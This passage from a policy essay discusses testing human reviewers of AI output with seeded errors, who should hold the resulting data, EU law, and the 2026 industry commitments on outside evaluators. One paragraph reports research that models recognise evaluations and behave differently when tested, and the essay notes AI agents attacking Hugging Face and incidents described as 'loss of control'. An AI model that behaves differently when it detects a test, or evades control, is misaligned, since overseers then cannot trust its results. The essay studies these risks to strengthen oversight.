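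score = share of seeded errors caught − share of good changes rejected

A reviewer who rejects at random scores about zero, however many changes they reject. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 80% of faults and wrongly rejected 1% of good items, scores 79 percentage points.

Managers can distort the results too. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of easy seeded errors and 50% of hard ones. If half the errors are easy, reviewers catch 70% overall. A manager who makes nine-tenths of them easy raises that to 86%, even though nobody is reviewing better. The person who chooses the seeded errors should therefore not be responsible for how quickly the team approves work.

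An AI model that reviews work may behave differently when it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment did not measure whether recognising a test changes what a model does, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work with OpenAI showed that awareness of being evaluated affects models' behaviour. An AI reviewer might therefore catch most errors planted to test it but be less careful with ordinary items, so a company would also need to track the faults that people later find in work the model approved.

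### Three possible custodians

The employer, an outside body or a regulator could hold the data, and each has a different weakness:

| Custodian | What it could see | Whether reviewers would trust it | Whether it could compel a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Names, logs, the reviewed items and faults found later | Least, because it also decides pay and dismissals | Yes, but slower review may cost it money |
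| Outside body | Whatever its contract with the employer allows | More, if it cannot pass on names and does not depend on the employer | No, unless the contract says so; it can recommend, publish or withdraw |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, possibly from many companies | Little, if it can use the data to punish | Yes, within its legal powers |

Team averages can reveal individual results, even if an employer promises to look at nothing else. Suppose 20 reviewers each see the same number of seeded errors and catch 75% on average. If a manager also learns that 19 of them average 76%, the remaining reviewer's rate is (20 × 75) − (19 × 76), or 56%. A custodian would have to refuse requests for overlapping groups as well as for very small ones.

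Employers may also prefer not to collect the data at all, because a court could demand it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company in that position might not want a record showing how few errors its reviewers catch. Fear of litigation similarly discouraged US airlines from monitoring flight data in the 1990s.

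An outside body could keep the original records where managers could not search them, as the University of Texas did for LOSA. It would need enough access and staff to understand what it held. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Counting the seeded errors that reviewers missed is much simpler, but an outside body that also wanted to judge whether approved changes were faulty could face the same problem.

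A regulator could compare companies and order corrections, but reviewers would have reason to fear a regulator that held their names. The FAA avoids much of this problem by receiving summary data and leaving names with the airline's gatekeeper.

The best arrangement would probably divide the data similarly. An outside body would hold the reviewers' names and choose the seeded errors. A gatekeeper there could contact reviewers who missed many errors. The employer would receive team results, and the regulator would receive summaries and a record of each correction.

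A written agreement would have to set out the exceptions in advance, as in European aviation. Using a script to approve changes automatically, for example, is different from missing an error at the end of a long shift. Reviewers would also need some power to enforce the agreement. They could elect a representative who can suspend the programme if managers misuse the data, as a pilots' association can withdraw from LOSA.

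### What the law requires and permits

The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include detailed rules on human oversight, do not yet apply as of December 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people's credit. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Most code review would fall outside these duties, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use.

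Three articles matter most for reviewers:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to override or stop it, and to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on its output.
- Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system's operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

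A deployer could do all this without learning whether its reviewers catch errors. Article 12 does not generally require logs to show who checked a result or for how long, though logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, must identify the people who verified the results. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor "the operation of the high-risk AI system", which a company could take to mean the software alone. Neither article mentions seeded errors or detection rates.

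Six months of logs are also too few to compare the same season in two years. Keeping them longer creates a problem under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The company can largely avoid this problem by keeping monthly team figures that identify nobody and deleting the individual records.

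The GDPR applies to reviewer data because a record of how long a named person spent on each item is personal data. The employer needs a legal basis for collecting it, and consent is rarely valid because employees can't easily refuse. The employer must also limit collection to what it needs, tell reviewers what it records and why, and assess the risks beforehand if the monitoring is likely to affect them seriously. It could use seeded errors under these rules, provided it tells reviewers about the practice, but it would not have to say which items are fake.

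The GDPR also restricts employers' use of data for purposes incompatible with the one they collected it for. A company that says it is collecting data only to test its review process will have difficulty using that data to discipline someone. But it could announce both purposes from the start, so a signed promise not to punish reviewers would protect them better.

Software that scores reviewers may come under the AI Act, whose high-risk list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives. The Act already bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons.

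Legal protection for monitored staff varies by country. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which has a say in whether and how their employer introduces technology that can monitor them. A council could negotiate something close to a LOSA agreement. US federal law sets few limits on monitoring work done on an employer's own systems. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, but notice doesn't stop an employer from using the data to dismiss someone.

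None of these laws contains a protection like the FAA's promise not to use flight data for enforcement. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but not a reviewer whose own record shows careless approvals. Lawmakers could offer companies and their reviewers the same bargain as in US aviation, but they would need to define its exceptions clearly, because the FAA excludes "deliberate acts" without defining them.

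### What the September 2026 commitments cover

In September 2026, leading AI developers promised to let outsiders check their safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its claimed practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged similar access.

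That description is broad enough to include staff review of AI output. Anthropic then chose the consulting company Accenture to provide evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says they will be able to talk to employees, follow decisions about building and deploying models, and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. If Anthropic has promised that people will review certain work, the evaluators could check whether that review happens. But the tasks Anthropic lists are tests of models and their safeguards, and it acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they report.

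Accenture's independence is also in doubt. Anthropic will pay it directly, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding should replace this in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers called for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

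On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) sets out four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
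3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's fourth layer could give findings more force than Klinect's proposed review board of line pilots, which could only take solutions to management. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord would cover human review if a company treated review as one of its controls, but none of the four layers mentions review by name.

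OpenAI's first agreements under these commitments, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November, are easier to judge:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and possibly its monitoring systems later |
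| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

All four agreements cover models and the systems for testing or monitoring them, but not how carefully OpenAI's staff review AI output. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that none of the assessors would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, comes closest to such a check. It is to include information on how test results inform release decisions, which might show whether the results ever change those decisions.

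The terms also show how little control an outside custodian might have. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce receives no payment from OpenAI and will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These safeguards are useful, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

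Apollo's staff may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved. They must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). LOSA observers can question a crew during cruise without a manager's approval. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

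A dispute at OpenAI shows how easily staff could come to fear talking to outsiders. The company dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed this account. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe their dismissed colleagues are unlikely to tell an outsider that they approve work without reading it.

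### How far the comparison with aviation holds

AI review is in some ways easier to monitor than flying. Reviewers may make dozens of similar decisions a day, and the software already records many of them. A company can also plant errors in real work to see whether reviewers notice them, a test no airline would run on a passenger flight.

However, a company can replace the AI model behind its reviewers' work overnight, while an airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades. Whether the company can build a baseline before the model changes depends on the size of its review team. To confirm a fall in detection from 80% to 70%, the team of 20 described earlier would need about three weeks of seeded errors in each period being compared. A lone reviewer who sees one seeded error a day would need more than a year, and the model would probably have changed by then.

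A new model may also make different kinds of mistakes. The company could keep some seeded errors of the old kind, add some that resemble the new model's mistakes, and report the results for each kind separately. If reviewers catch the old errors as often as before but miss many new ones, they probably need training in the new model's faults. If they catch fewer of both, it's more likely that they have become less careful or have a heavier workload.

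AI reviewers are also much less organised than pilots, whom an airline can't easily replace. Many are software developers or contract workers without a union, and some are individual users approving an agent's actions on their own computers. Belonging to a profession isn't enough either, since Cigna's reviewers were doctors and still signed denials in batches.

The people who approve AI output often aren't harmed by their mistakes. Pilots are aboard the aircraft they fly, and a crash can be very costly for an airline. But when a reviewer wrongly approves the refusal of an insurance claim, the patient is harmed, and fast approval may save the insurer money even when the refusal is wrong.

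AI developers also have a commercial interest in these measurements. A company selling automatic approval benefits from evidence that people review badly, as Anthropic did when it tested people with dangerous commands. A company selling AI for medical or financial decisions may benefit from evidence that human review works well. The results would be more credible if someone without a stake in them chose the errors used to test reviewers and published both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.
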